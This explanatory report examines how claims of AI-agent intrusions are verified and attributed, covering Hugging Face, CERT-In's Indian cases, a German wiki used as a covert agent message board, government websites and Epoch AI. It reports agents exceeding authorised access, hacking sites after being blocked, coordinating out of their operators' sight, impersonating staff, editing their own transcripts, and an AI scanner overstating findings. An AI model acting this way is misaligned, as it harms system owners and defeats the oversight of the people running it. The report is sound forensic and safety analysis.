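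The faked tool calls the reviewers found in the transcripts were all small, obvious tests, but a careful fake would be harder to spot.

The dates don't match exactly either. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts early on 9 July, but the reviewers place the first use of its credentials on 10 July and the main attack on 11 July. Hugging Face may have counted preparations in the outside sandbox that came before any contact with its servers. Why the attack faded is also unclear. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the reviewers couldn't establish, and Hugging Face also removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected servers.

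These gaps concern details. The victim, the company that ran the agents and a third company whose customer's system the agents used all confirm the central facts, which OpenAI had strong reason to deny if it could.

### Break-ins that governments reported

Agents have also reportedly reached government systems. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* mentions a breach at the Australian government and the compromise of some US government websites among well-known cases of agents escaping a test. It doesn't date either incident or name the models or systems involved. This shows that people were reporting such breaches, but not what an agent reached or when either government found out.

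NDTV describes the US sites as compromised, but the Associated Press reported in a September 2026 headline that OpenAI's agents had "probed" government sites. Probing a website means testing it for weaknesses, which an agent can do without getting in.

CERT-In, the Indian government's national cybersecurity team, published a warning on its *Advisories* page dated 15 October 2026 and rated it critical. Several AI companies had told CERT-In that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models used credentials that the organisations had left exposed to read business records, including personal data and confidential material. CERT-In writes that these actions went beyond what the models' tasks authorised.

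None of the affected organisations had noticed the access. In each case, the AI company discovered it in an internal review and reported it.

The advisory is good evidence that the break-ins took place, since an AI company has little to gain from admitting to a break-in that didn't happen. Outsiders can't check much beyond that, because CERT-In named neither the AI companies nor the victims, as NDTV points out, and didn't give the number of cases, the models or the safeguards in use. It is also unclear how far CERT-In checked the companies' statements against the victims' logs.

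In its own investigations, CERT-In separately found criminals using open-source hacking agents to attack Indian organisations for money, so the evidence for this campaign doesn't depend on an AI company's disclosure. The agents cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days. CERT-In doesn't identify the models those agents used either.

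### When the victim has noticed nothing

A company's statement that it has seen no break-in is often the first response to a claim that an agent got in. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely the company would have been to notice. Let $p$ be the probability of a break-in before the company is asked, and $d$ the chance that it would detect a real one and admit it. If the company reports nothing, and would never report a break-in that didn't happen, the probability becomes

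$$P(\text{break-in} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. If the company would detect nine in ten break-ins, its silence lowers that probability to 9%. If it would detect one in ten, the probability falls only to 47%.

The Indian cases don't give a value for $d$, because they reached CERT-In through AI companies' disclosures, and an organisation that had caught an agent by itself might have reported it as an ordinary attack. A victim can notice first, as Hugging Face did. But the Indian organisations didn't notice that their confidential records had been accessed, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered didn't notice either, so the chance of detection is clearly low for some victims.

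Looking for known traces can miss a break-in. According to Rapid7, PaperCut warned its customers that a server without any of the published signs could still be compromised. A missing or shortened log file was one of the signs to look for.

India requires organisations to report an incident within six hours of noticing it, so the rule doesn't help with break-ins they miss. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* reports that CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days. This advice is more relevant to missed break-ins, because an organisation that hears from an AI company months later can still look up what the agent did.

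Even keeping logs for 180 days can be too short. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, at least 182 days later. By then, a victim that deleted its logs after 180 days would have had no record of the day the agent got in.

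## How is an intrusion traced to an AI model and its operator?

An organisation can often tell from its own logs that software carried out an intrusion. The logs rarely show which AI model was involved or who was running it, so investigators usually also need records from the AI company or the operator. Hugging Face, for instance, learned whose agents had broken in only when OpenAI said so.

### Software, model and operator

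A headline such as "OpenAI's agents attacked a website" contains three claims: that software, not a person, carried out the attack, that the software used an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI was running it. An investigator has to check each one separately, because criminals also use OpenAI's products and an ordinary script can attack a website without an AI model.

| Question | Useful traces | How they can mislead |
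|---|---|---|
| Was it software or a person? | The speed, number and regularity of the actions | A script can be as fast as an agent, and a person may have chosen every target |
| Which model was it? | Names the agent gives itself, repeated strings of text, the AI company's records of requests | Anyone can type a name or copy a string |
| Who ran it? | Network addresses, and account records at cloud and AI companies | Relays hide addresses, cloud companies rent to anyone, and the account may be stolen |

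The AI company's account records are usually the best evidence of which model an agent used. When a model runs on the company's servers, every request arrives through an account, and the company can compare the times and contents of those requests with the victim's log. A model that people run on their own computers, like the one in PromptLock, leaves no such record.

Network addresses are harder to fake than names. A website sends its reply to the visitor's address, so a visitor who gave a false one would get nothing back. But the visitor can rent a computer at another address or send requests through a relay such as Tor.

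The weight of a clue depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true. For the claim that OpenAI ran the agents, it is

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{clue if OpenAI ran them})}{P(\text{clue if someone else ran them})}$$

A clue with a weight of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If the odds start out even, two clues with a weight of 5 each raise them to 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%. The weights can be multiplied like this only if the clues are independent. Someone who wanted to blame OpenAI could put its name in both a username and a message, and the second mention would then add nothing to the first.

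### Whose idea was the post?

Even when an agent clearly posted something, a person may have told it what to write. This doubt arose in early 2026 with Moltbook, a website where AI agents talk to each other. Their discussions looked intelligent enough to worry some people that the "singularity" had arrived, according to RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), an Australian university newsletter. But a human hacker had easily manipulated the site, and programming experts told the New York Times that much of the conversation was meaningless.

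RMIT cites Esteban Ponce de León of DFR Lab, who describes a break in the "attribution chain" in which a person programs an agent, the agent posts something, and readers take the post for the AI's own behaviour.

The timing of posts can help to separate the two. If an agent's software wakes it every half hour, its posts will be evenly spaced unless a person steps in and prompts it. A common measure of this is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average:

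$$CV = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Suppose the gaps between one account's posts are 29, 31, 30 and 30 minutes, and another's are 2, 5, 3 and 110 minutes. Both average 30 minutes, but the first account has a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.02 and the second about 1.5. The first looks like software on a timer, and the second looks more like a person who posted several times in one sitting and then left.

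This test has limits. An agent that answers whenever another agent writes to it will post irregularly without human help, and a person can schedule posts to look regular. Timing also can't show whose idea a post was. If someone tells an agent once to write about overthrowing humanity, it may then do so every half hour.

### The German wiki

The best-documented case of tracing agents from the outside involves DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. In May and June 2026, AI agents turned it into a message board. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale noticed the activity in late August and published their evidence on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki.

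They found about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki. The agents were working on timed research questions, usually five in a row. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so they used the wiki to swap answers and predict which questions would come next. Their operator had intended them to read the internet but not write to it.

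OpenAI has since acknowledged that the agents were its own, which makes it possible to judge how well the earlier clues pointed to it.

| Clue | Another possible explanation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 edits in a week, or one every 47 seconds | An ordinary script | Strong evidence of software |
| About half of the account names referred to OpenAI | Anyone can choose such a name | Weak |
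| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure | Microsoft rents Azure to many customers | Weak evidence that OpenAI was the operator |
| ChatGPT's page-fetching tool opened pages minutes after agents edited them | A customer's agents could use the same tool | Strong for OpenAI's technology, weak for the operator |
| More than 3,700 agent names over six weeks, on what looked like test questions | A customer with a large budget | Moderate evidence of an AI developer |
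| Visits from OpenAI addresses began on 21 June, and the posts stopped on 22 June | OpenAI may have cut off a customer | Strong evidence that OpenAI intervened |
| OpenAI said the agents were its own | It had little reason to admit this falsely | Very strong |

The names were also weak evidence because some contained dates that were probably false, such as "OpenAIJul3Watcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The researchers think each agent had been told that it was running on a different, randomly chosen date, so an investigator who took these dates literally would have put the activity in the wrong months.

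The page-fetching tool was easier to trace because OpenAI publishes the addresses the tool uses. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June, about one every seven seconds. An outsider trying to cast suspicion on OpenAI could have asked ChatGPT to open a few wiki pages, but keeping up that rate for a month would have been hard and expensive.

The researchers link 55 visiting addresses to OpenAI's staff. A public registry assigns 13 of them to OpenAI, which is enough to show that someone at OpenAI's offices was looking at the wiki. The researchers added the other 42 because those visitors browsed in a very similar way, a judgement that is much easier to get wrong than a registry match.

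The posts could have stopped on 22 June because DseWiki's moderators were deleting pages. That explanation became less likely later in September, when other researchers found that agents had looked for many of the same data through an unrelated website. Those requests also stopped on 22 June, so someone probably switched off the agents.

### Was it OpenAI or one of its customers?

Before OpenAI commented, the hardest question was whether it had run the agents itself. The researchers considered whether an outside customer had rented computers on Azure and used OpenAI's models on them. They thought this was unlikely, partly because they couldn't find the questions in any public test and six weeks of such activity would have been expensive. They also argued that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked at least one of the hacking methods if a customer had run the agents.

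The argument from safeguards is the weakest of these, since other attackers have used Claude and Codex despite the filters. The visits from OpenAI's offices are also inconclusive, because the company could have discovered a customer's agents and suspended the account. Each clue made an internal run more likely, but only OpenAI's records could rule out a customer.

In its first response, OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't meaningfully comment on a report that Reuters and the researchers had declined to share with it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. But OpenAI also said that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in, and cited its own analysis to dispute that the agents had tried to hack the wiki, so it already knew something about the case.

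Insider.gr's *OpenAI* reports that after Reuters published the story, OpenAI confirmed on X that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards. The company did not say what it had known or when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when.

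This confirms who ran the agents, but not every detail of the researchers' account. The clues also can't show which OpenAI model wrote the posts, so a claim that it was a particular product, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, would need evidence from inside the company. The researchers say the agents' motives are similarly hard to establish from outside, because they could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their reasoning, which OpenAI holds.

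Much of the outside evidence survived by luck. DseWiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, even after someone deletes the page, so the researchers could rebuild most of what the moderators had removed. Another affected site keeps only edits longer than 100 characters, and some deleted pages cannot be recovered.

The OECD's public list of AI incidents gives the wrong dates for this case. It has two machine-written entries on the case, both from 4 September 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts their start in May 2023. The case actually dates from 2026, so anyone counting incidents from the list could record it as two separate events in earlier years.

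### Why later finds are less certain

Within hours of the report, volunteers found similar posts elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

The volunteers disagree about how many sites the agents used. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report counts of at least 10, 18 and 23 from different investigators, and Axios gives at least 14 from a group called Swarmchasers. These counts can't be added together because many of the sites are the same. The six groups whose findings Reuters reviewed used different methods but agreed that the total was above 10, though Reuters couldn't verify each claim.

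These finds are weaker than the original case because most consist of a handful of posts, which leaves less text to compare and no long record of addresses or visits. Volunteers can usually read the posts but can't see who was running the agents, and they also haven't traced most of the sites to any company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki when Axios published its article.

The usual method is to match text on a new site with text on DseWiki. If the match is good, OpenAI's admission about the wiki becomes evidence about the new site too. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure that the same agents wrote both sets of posts and 99% sure that OpenAI ran the agents on DseWiki. The probability that OpenAI's agents wrote the new posts by this route is then

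$$0.80 \times 0.99 \approx 79\%$$

The match is therefore the weak point, and its value depends on how unusual the text is. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found the same codes, file numbers and links on several sites, according to Inc. Russia. On a Polish text-sharing site, agents had listed six ways to download two US budget documents, and a wiki about video games contained links to the same files. A file number is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who wants the document will use it. It is more unusual to find that number on a wiki about video games, or to find messages that hand over tasks in nearly the same words as thousands of posts on DseWiki.

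Dates can strengthen a match, because wording, subject and date are much less likely to all match by chance than any one of them alone. The Polish site had almost 120 messages about cancer statistics for the US state of Iowa, most of them dated 16 June. On the same day, activity on DseWiki jumped and its agents began to coordinate in large numbers.

A search for matches will also produce false ones. The internet is large enough that some unrelated pages will share a phrase or file number with 18,000 posts, and an AI agent told to find matches may confidently report poor ones. Network addresses can help rule out false matches, but not when the edits came through Tor.

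Nolan's later article, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026), describes the agents on these sites as "seemingly built by OpenAI". That wording fits the evidence better than the headline, which calls them OpenAI's agents. The article also covers a chemistry wiki where agents made close to 30 edits.

### How someone could forge the traces

The researchers published a searchable copy of the agents' posts, which let other people check their work. It also gave anyone names, phrases and codes to imitate. Many of the affected sites accept edits from strangers, so a prankster could write "OpenAIResearcher" on an old wiki and claim to have found another swarm.

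Some records are even easier to fake than a wiki page. At the University of Toronto, agents wrote data into the public click statistics of a link-shortening service. Inc. Russia points out that any visitor can add to the statistics page and that the service doesn't check what they add. An entry therefore shows that someone added the text, but not that an agent did.

The date of a post therefore matters, because a post that existed before 4 September can't be a copy of the published data, although a person could still have written it for other reasons. The date should come from the website's server or from an archive that saved the page at the time, because the poster can write any date in the text. A post that first appeared after publication needs supporting evidence that a forger couldn't copy from the report, such as a matching record at OpenAI.

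Some traces are much harder to forge than others. An outsider can easily type a company's name but can't easily make visits come from IP addresses registered to that company. In the wiki case, the strongest outside evidence came from the server's records of who connected, rather than from the agents' own posts, which anyone could have written.

### Government and university websites

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers led by the non-profit laboratory Transluce traced agents through urlquery.net, a free security service that opens web addresses on request and publishes a report on each. They found about 30,000 such scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

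Agents used the scanning service to reach websites that had blocked them. The target's log is misleading in these cases because the request appears to come from the service. However, the public reports recorded what the agents had asked the service to open, so the researchers could use those reports to trace the agents.

A second report by Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), added evidence from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way.

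| Target | Date in 2026 | What happened | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | The agents looked for weaknesses, apparently without success | No direct link |
| Data USA, a site with public US statistics | 28 May | The same | Direct link to agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | A firewall blocked the agents, who then got a public file from another of its servers | Direct link to the same agents |
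| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | About 900 requests and a failed hacking attempt | Unconfirmed |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | More than 200,000 requests and a failed hacking attempt | Unconfirmed |

All of these agents seem to have been looking for public data, and they tried to hack the sites only after ordinary requests failed. The researchers found no case in which an agent reached non-public information, but TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* describes the agents as searching for private information. It also mentions an earlier report that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website and reached internal infrastructure. If that was the same incident, the scans support the much smaller claim that agents got around a block to fetch an already public file.

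The researchers are less confident about earlier activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), the earliest clear case is from 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried more elaborate methods as each one failed. The same technique appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, many of them for data that the agents on DseWiki were also looking for. These requests stopped on the same day as the wiki posts.

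Requests from November 2025 were cruder. They were for Thai government statistics and old theme park data, and the main reason to connect them with the later agents is that the subjects are the same. This is a much weaker link, because a student or a journalist might also want Thai statistics.

The attack on the US Department of Education's website shows how a clue can point to the wrong company. The agents seem to have been answering a DeepSearchQA question about school counsellors and bullying. Google created that test, but AI companies use each other's tests, so the question suggests that someone was testing or training the agents but isn't evidence that they were Google's.

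Another agent tried to register with the US Bureau of Economic Analysis under the name "OpenAI Research". Like the usernames on DseWiki, the name is weak evidence of who ran the agent until a network address or company record supports it. Cable and colleagues said they couldn't confidently attribute all of the new attempts to OpenAI, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*. OpenAI has separately acknowledged that its agents used several US government websites in unexpected ways, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

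The targets could assess the damage without knowing who was responsible. The US Department of Education reported no impact, and Canada's national cybersecurity centre found no sign that government systems had been compromised. Those statements are evidence about the outcome but don't help identify the agents.

The public scan reports may also omit some of what the agents did. On 14 June, agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account with the scanning service, which lets account holders keep their scans private. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that they "cannot rule out successful attempts".

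### What Epoch AI could see

In October 2026, a website's owner watched AI agents attack the site as it happened and later learned who was running them, but couldn't confirm which model they used. The operator, a research company called Trajectory Labs, was testing how agents would react to an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up.

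On 20 October the agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and test records. Epoch noticed the traffic and set up a decoy address and a hotline where agents could write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch had received 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Some senders claimed to be real Epoch employees, and others claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the data.

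The decoy gave Epoch good evidence that software was attacking it, since the requests averaged more than three per second. The messages didn't reliably show who was behind the attack, because the agents were lying about who they were. An agent that poses as an Epoch employee could just as easily lie about which model it uses.

Trajectory Labs discovered the attack when it read its agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. This brought together records from both sides. If the 487 messages in Epoch's inbox also appear in Trajectory Labs' transcripts with the same wording and times, Trajectory Labs' agents almost certainly sent them.

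There is less evidence for which model was used. Trajectory Labs identified it as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the safeguards built into Google's API switched on. Epoch says it did not independently verify which models took part. Trajectory Labs is in a good position to know because it chose the model, and it has no obvious reason to name the wrong one. But the identification still comes from one organisation, and a news report that repeats it adds no evidence.

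Reports also differ on the number of agents. TecnoAndroid and Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* both give about 40 for 20 October, while Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80 for the test without specifying a day. The tests continued in several rounds until Trajectory Labs suspended them on 2 November, so 40 may be the number that attacked on the first day and 80 the number over a longer period. One of the figures may also be wrong.

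The difference doesn't affect the main finding. With 40 agents, each would have sent the decoy about 910 requests in three hours, or one every 12 seconds. With 80, each would have sent one every 24 seconds. Nobody keeps up either pace by hand for three hours, but neither figure helps identify the model.

Google should be able to tell from its records for 20 October which model answered the agents' requests, because its API would have received them through Trajectory Labs' account. Punto Informatico reports that Google has been told about the test, but not that it has confirmed the model. Confirmation would be evidence that these attacks came from a model available to customers, with its usual safeguards on, although the testers had deliberately given it an impossible task and urged it to keep going.

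## How would a claim of access be checked?

In an invented example, a bank customer posts a screenshot in which a chatbot writes, "I entered the bank and printed a letter at the Mill Street branch." The message describes two events, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence of both. Real claims often have the same problem. A reader, a journalist or a security team could check this one in eight steps.

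1. State the claim exactly: which system, what action, at what time and by which model.
2. Find out what tools and credentials the agent had.
3. Get the full transcript, including the tool results.
4. Ask the system's owner or a third party for matching logs.
5. Look for the effect itself, in this case the letter.
6. Rule out a person, a copy or a simulation.
7. Repeat the action under observation.
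8. Grade the result as unsupported, consistent, corroborated or confirmed.

The cheapest steps come first. If the chatbot had no tools at all, nobody needs to contact the bank.

### What exactly is the claim?

"I entered the bank" could mean that the agent opened the bank's public website, signed in to the customer's own account, or got into the bank's internal network. Only the last would be a break-in. "Printed a letter" is also vague, because the agent may have created a PDF, asked the bank for a letter, or sent a file to the branch's printer.

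A checkable version of the claim would read: "Between 14:00 and 14:10 UK time on 3 November 2026, an agent in this customer's account, running on a named model, signed in to the bank's internal network without permission. It then sent a one-page letter to a printer at the Mill Street branch, which printed it." Either sentence could be true even if the other is false.

| | A letter came out at the branch | No letter came out |
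|---|---|---|
| The agent got into the internal network | Both halves are true, provided that the agent sent the letter | The printer was off, or the job never left the queue |
| The agent did not get in | A clerk printed a letter that the agent had requested through the website | The chatbot made up the story, or it was using a dummy bank |

The case in the lower left is the easiest to misjudge. The customer could hold up a real letter from the branch, and many people would take it as proof of a break-in. But the whole claim can't be more likely than its weaker half:

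$$P(\text{entry and letter}) \le \min\big(P(\text{entry}),\ P(\text{letter})\big)$$

If the letter is 95% certain and the entry 20%, the chance that both happened is at most 20%.

### What the agent had and what it did

In the invented case, the chatbot has a cloud browser, which the customer used to sign in to online banking a week earlier. The chatbot has no printing tool or staff login. The check needs to use the settings from the time of the claim, because the customer may have added or removed a connection since.

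The customer then exports the transcript. A screenshot would be much less useful, since it shows only what someone chose to capture. The export contains three relevant entries.

- At 14:02 the agent opened the bank's website, and the tool result showed the customer's account page.
- At 14:06 it filled in a form requesting a balance letter for collection at Mill Street. The website replied "Request received" and gave a reference number.
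- At 14:10 it wrote the message in the screenshot.

So the agent "entered the bank" as any customer does, with access the customer had granted. The website's reply shows that the bank received a request, but not that anyone printed a letter.

The checker also needs to know whether the transcript is complete. A tool call without a matching result suggests that part of the record is missing or that the run stopped early. If the agent could edit its own transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July, the checker needs outside evidence even when the transcript is complete.

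### Matching the bank's logs

The bank is unlikely to discuss a customer with a stranger, but the customer can ask for the sign-in history of their own account. If the customer gives the bank only the date and the account, and the bank replies with the reference number in the transcript, that is much stronger evidence than if the bank had confirmed a number the customer gave it.

At a large organisation, a matching time alone is weak evidence. If the bank has a million sign-ins a day, about 700 happen in an average minute, so somebody almost certainly signed in at 14:02. Stronger evidence would be a sign-in to this customer's account from an address that belongs to the AI company, followed by a letter request with the same reference number.

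Each computer stamps its log entries with the time on its own clock, which may be wrong, so logs from two computers can show an effect before its cause. The *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006), from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example in which one event seems to happen 45 seconds before another but really happened two minutes after it, because the two clocks disagree by 2 minutes and 45 seconds.

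To check for this, an investigator can compare several events that appear in both records:

$$d_i = t_i^{\text{bank}} - t_i^{\text{agent}}$$

If the gaps are −41, −39 and −40 seconds, the bank's clock is probably about 40 seconds slow and the records are consistent. If they are −300, 12 and 95 seconds, the entries probably describe different events. Time zones can add a difference of whole hours.

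Two logs may also have no detail in common, as in NIST's example of one source that records a visitor's network address but no username and another that records the username but no address. Connecting them requires a third record that contains both. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar chain, in which an investigator traces a network alarm to a computer, finds the user account in that computer's records, and uses a security program on the computer to see what the account did.

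#### Can the logs be wrong?

An intruder may have changed the log that an investigator wants to read. NIST advises particular caution with logs from a computer that someone has successfully attacked, because some malicious programs erase the traces of their own installation. If the chatbot really had broken into a bank server, an investigator would therefore have good reason to look beyond that server's log. Kent and colleagues recommend routinely sending copies of logs to a separate, secured server, where an intruder on the first machine can't alter them.

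Logs also run out of space. NIST gives the example of a log that keeps only the latest 10,000 events and may then overwrite the oldest. At 700 sign-ins a minute, such a log would lose its first entry in under 15 minutes. A bank should keep far more events, but anyone with a serious claim should still ask early.

Once investigators have a log, they need to show that nobody has changed it since. Kent and colleagues describe a chain of custody, a written list of everyone who held the evidence, what they did with it and when. Investigators work on a copy and compare its digest, a short string that a program calculates from a file, with that of the original. In practice, any change to a file changes its digest. Matching digests are very good evidence that the copy is faithful, but they don't show that the original was accurate. If an intruder deletes an entry on Monday and the bank copies the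 log on Tuesday, the digests will still match.

Even an intact log needs careful searching. Kent and colleagues give the example of a day's firewall log with millions of records, only five of which matter. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) points out that two examiners may find different parts of the relevant information. A second person should therefore repeat an important search without seeing the first person's results.

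The 2006 guides predate AI agents, but inaccurate clocks, overwritten logs and altered files cause the same problems whatever made the requests. NIST has had a draft replacement for the log guide since October 2023.

An outsider often can't get the best record. According to Kent and colleagues, getting an internet provider's logs typically takes a court order, and they advise investigators to look for the same information elsewhere. In the bank case, a confirmation email in the customer's mailbox could be used instead. It would come from the bank's mail system, so a technician could check where it originated.

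### Looking for the letter

The branch manager finds a one-page balance letter with the right reference number at the counter. The branch's print log shows that a clerk's account sent it to the printer at 14:31, 21 minutes after the chatbot wrote that the letter had been printed.

The letter is therefore real and resulted from the agent's request, but a clerk operated the printer. The chatbot's message was false when it appeared at 14:10, because the letter did not exist yet. The log shows who printed the letter, which can't be determined from the paper alone because it would look the same whether a clerk or an intruder had printed it.

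A photograph of the letter would have been much weaker evidence. Anyone with a home printer can put a bank's logo on a page, and a photo can't show which machine produced the page. A printer record showing only "completed" would not have been conclusive either.

### A person, a copy or a simulation

Kent and colleagues recommend that when an event has several plausible explanations, investigators try to prove or disprove each one. That means working out what traces each explanation would have left.

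| Other explanation | What it would leave behind | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The customer made the request by hand | A sign-in from the customer's home address, and no matching tool call | The bank's sign-in history and the transcript |
| A bank employee printed the letter | A staff account on the print job | The branch's print log |
| The agent repeated details from an older letter | An old date or balance, and a source in the customer's files | The mailbox and earlier tool results |
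| The website was a dummy | An unfamiliar web address, and no trace at the real bank | The tool results and the bank's logs |

"A copy" covers anything the agent could have obtained without entering the system. A chatbot that quotes a confidential bank memo may have found it in the customer's email, on a public website or in an old data leak. If the memo is genuine, the agent had the text, but it could have come from any of these sources. A recent detail, such as a balance that changed that morning, is better evidence of access.

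A checker can't rule out a simulation from the transcript alone and needs the real bank's log to do so. In the invented case, the log contains the sign-in and the request, so the website was real.

### Repeating it with planted markers

If the bank's logs no longer exist, the checker can still test whether the agent can do what the chatbot described. The checker needs to run the test on their own system or have the bank's written agreement. The test shows what the agent can do now, so success makes the original claim more plausible but doesn't show that the agent did this on 3 November.

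A failed repeat says even less. An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts will fail five times in a row with a probability of

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

The bank may also have closed the gap, or the AI company may have changed the model.

Planted markers make such a test far more convincing. A planted marker, like the flag in a cyber test, is a unique secret whose appearance elsewhere shows that someone reached it. Suppose the bank stores a random eight-digit code in a file on its internal network. The chance of guessing the code in one try is 1 in 100 million.

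The odds are worse if the agent writes down a lot of numbers or the bank plants several codes. With $k$ different eight-digit numbers in the agent's output and $m$ planted codes, the chance of at least one accidental match is roughly

$$P \approx \frac{k \times m}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

With 5,000 numbers and 20 codes, the chance of a match is 0.1%, which is still small but 100,000 times the chance that a single guess is right. A longer code solves the problem.

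If the agent returns the right code, someone or something almost certainly read the code, but the bank still doesn't know who or how. An employee may have told it to the customer, who typed it into the chat. Or it may have come from a backup of the file on a less secure machine. The bank can narrow down the possibilities by putting a different code in every location, including the backup, and by having a program create and place the codes so that no employee sees them. A log of who opened each file would also help.

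A decoy login gives more information than a code in a file. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the login, so any attempt is suspicious, and the system can record the attempt's time and network address. The attempt shows that someone had the decoy password, but identifying an agent as the source also requires a matching tool call in its transcript.

To check a claim that an agent can print, the observer makes up a new code during the test and gives it to the agent, while a second person waits at the printer. Because the code is new, a page with that code can't have been printed in advance. The second person must not know the code, or they could print the page themselves. Putting a code in a bank file for the agent to read wouldn't test this, because reading a file and operating a printer are different kinds of access.

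The tester should also give the codes to a third party before the test, so that nobody can accuse the tester of choosing them to fit the agent's answer. Publishing a digest of an eight-digit code instead isn't safe, because an ordinary computer can calculate the digests of all 100 million possible codes and find the match.

### How curl checks reports written with AI

Software projects have had to check many security claims written by AI. One of the best-documented examples is curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures on how many reports are correct. The reports concern flaws in curl's code, so the figures don't measure how often agents break into systems, but they are useful evidence of which checks work.

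curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. Confirmed vulnerabilities made up more than 15% of the reports in earlier years, but fewer than 5% in 2025, according to Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Each report occupied three or four people, usually for at least half an hour. Even at the low end, that comes to

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 \text{ hours}}{0.05} = 30 \text{ hours}$$

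of work for every real vulnerability. Long, well-written false reports took the most time to disprove. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines a fabricated report. The report named a function that doesn't exist in curl, described a crash that doesn't happen, and included a made-up session from a debugger, a tool programmers use to inspect a running program. The technical detail made the report look well researched, but searching the code for the function's name would have exposed it as fake.

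curl failed to screen out AI-written reports by asking reporters whether they had used AI. It added the question to its form, but people stopped admitting AI use after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough.

The reports later improved. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, although almost every report now involved AI. By October, made-up reports had practically disappeared, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). A rule that discarded every report written with AI would by then have discarded real vulnerabilities.

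Many reports now come with a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the fault. The curl team can run the reproducer on its own copy of the software, so it doesn't have to trust the reporter or the model. Running it is equivalent to repeating a claimed action under observation. A reproducer proves that the fault exists, but people still have to decide whether the fault matters for security.

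AI reports now go wrong most often at that decision. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model produced a report on curl with five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one of them, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation. The AI report used the word "confirmed" before anyone on the curl team had looked at the findings.

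A larger batch, of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, arrived on 5 November from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source software. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl team assessed them.

| The curl team's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| An ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

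The scanner had found a real problem in 41 cases (91%), but only five were the kind of problem it claimed. The chatbot in the bank case made a similar mistake when it reached a real bank website and described an ordinary sign-in as entering the bank. A checker should therefore verify what happened separately from what the agent called it. The fix proposed in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

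Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains the 11%. The team was also judging its own software and may have been too lenient. Curl published all 45 reports, so outsiders can check the team's judgments.

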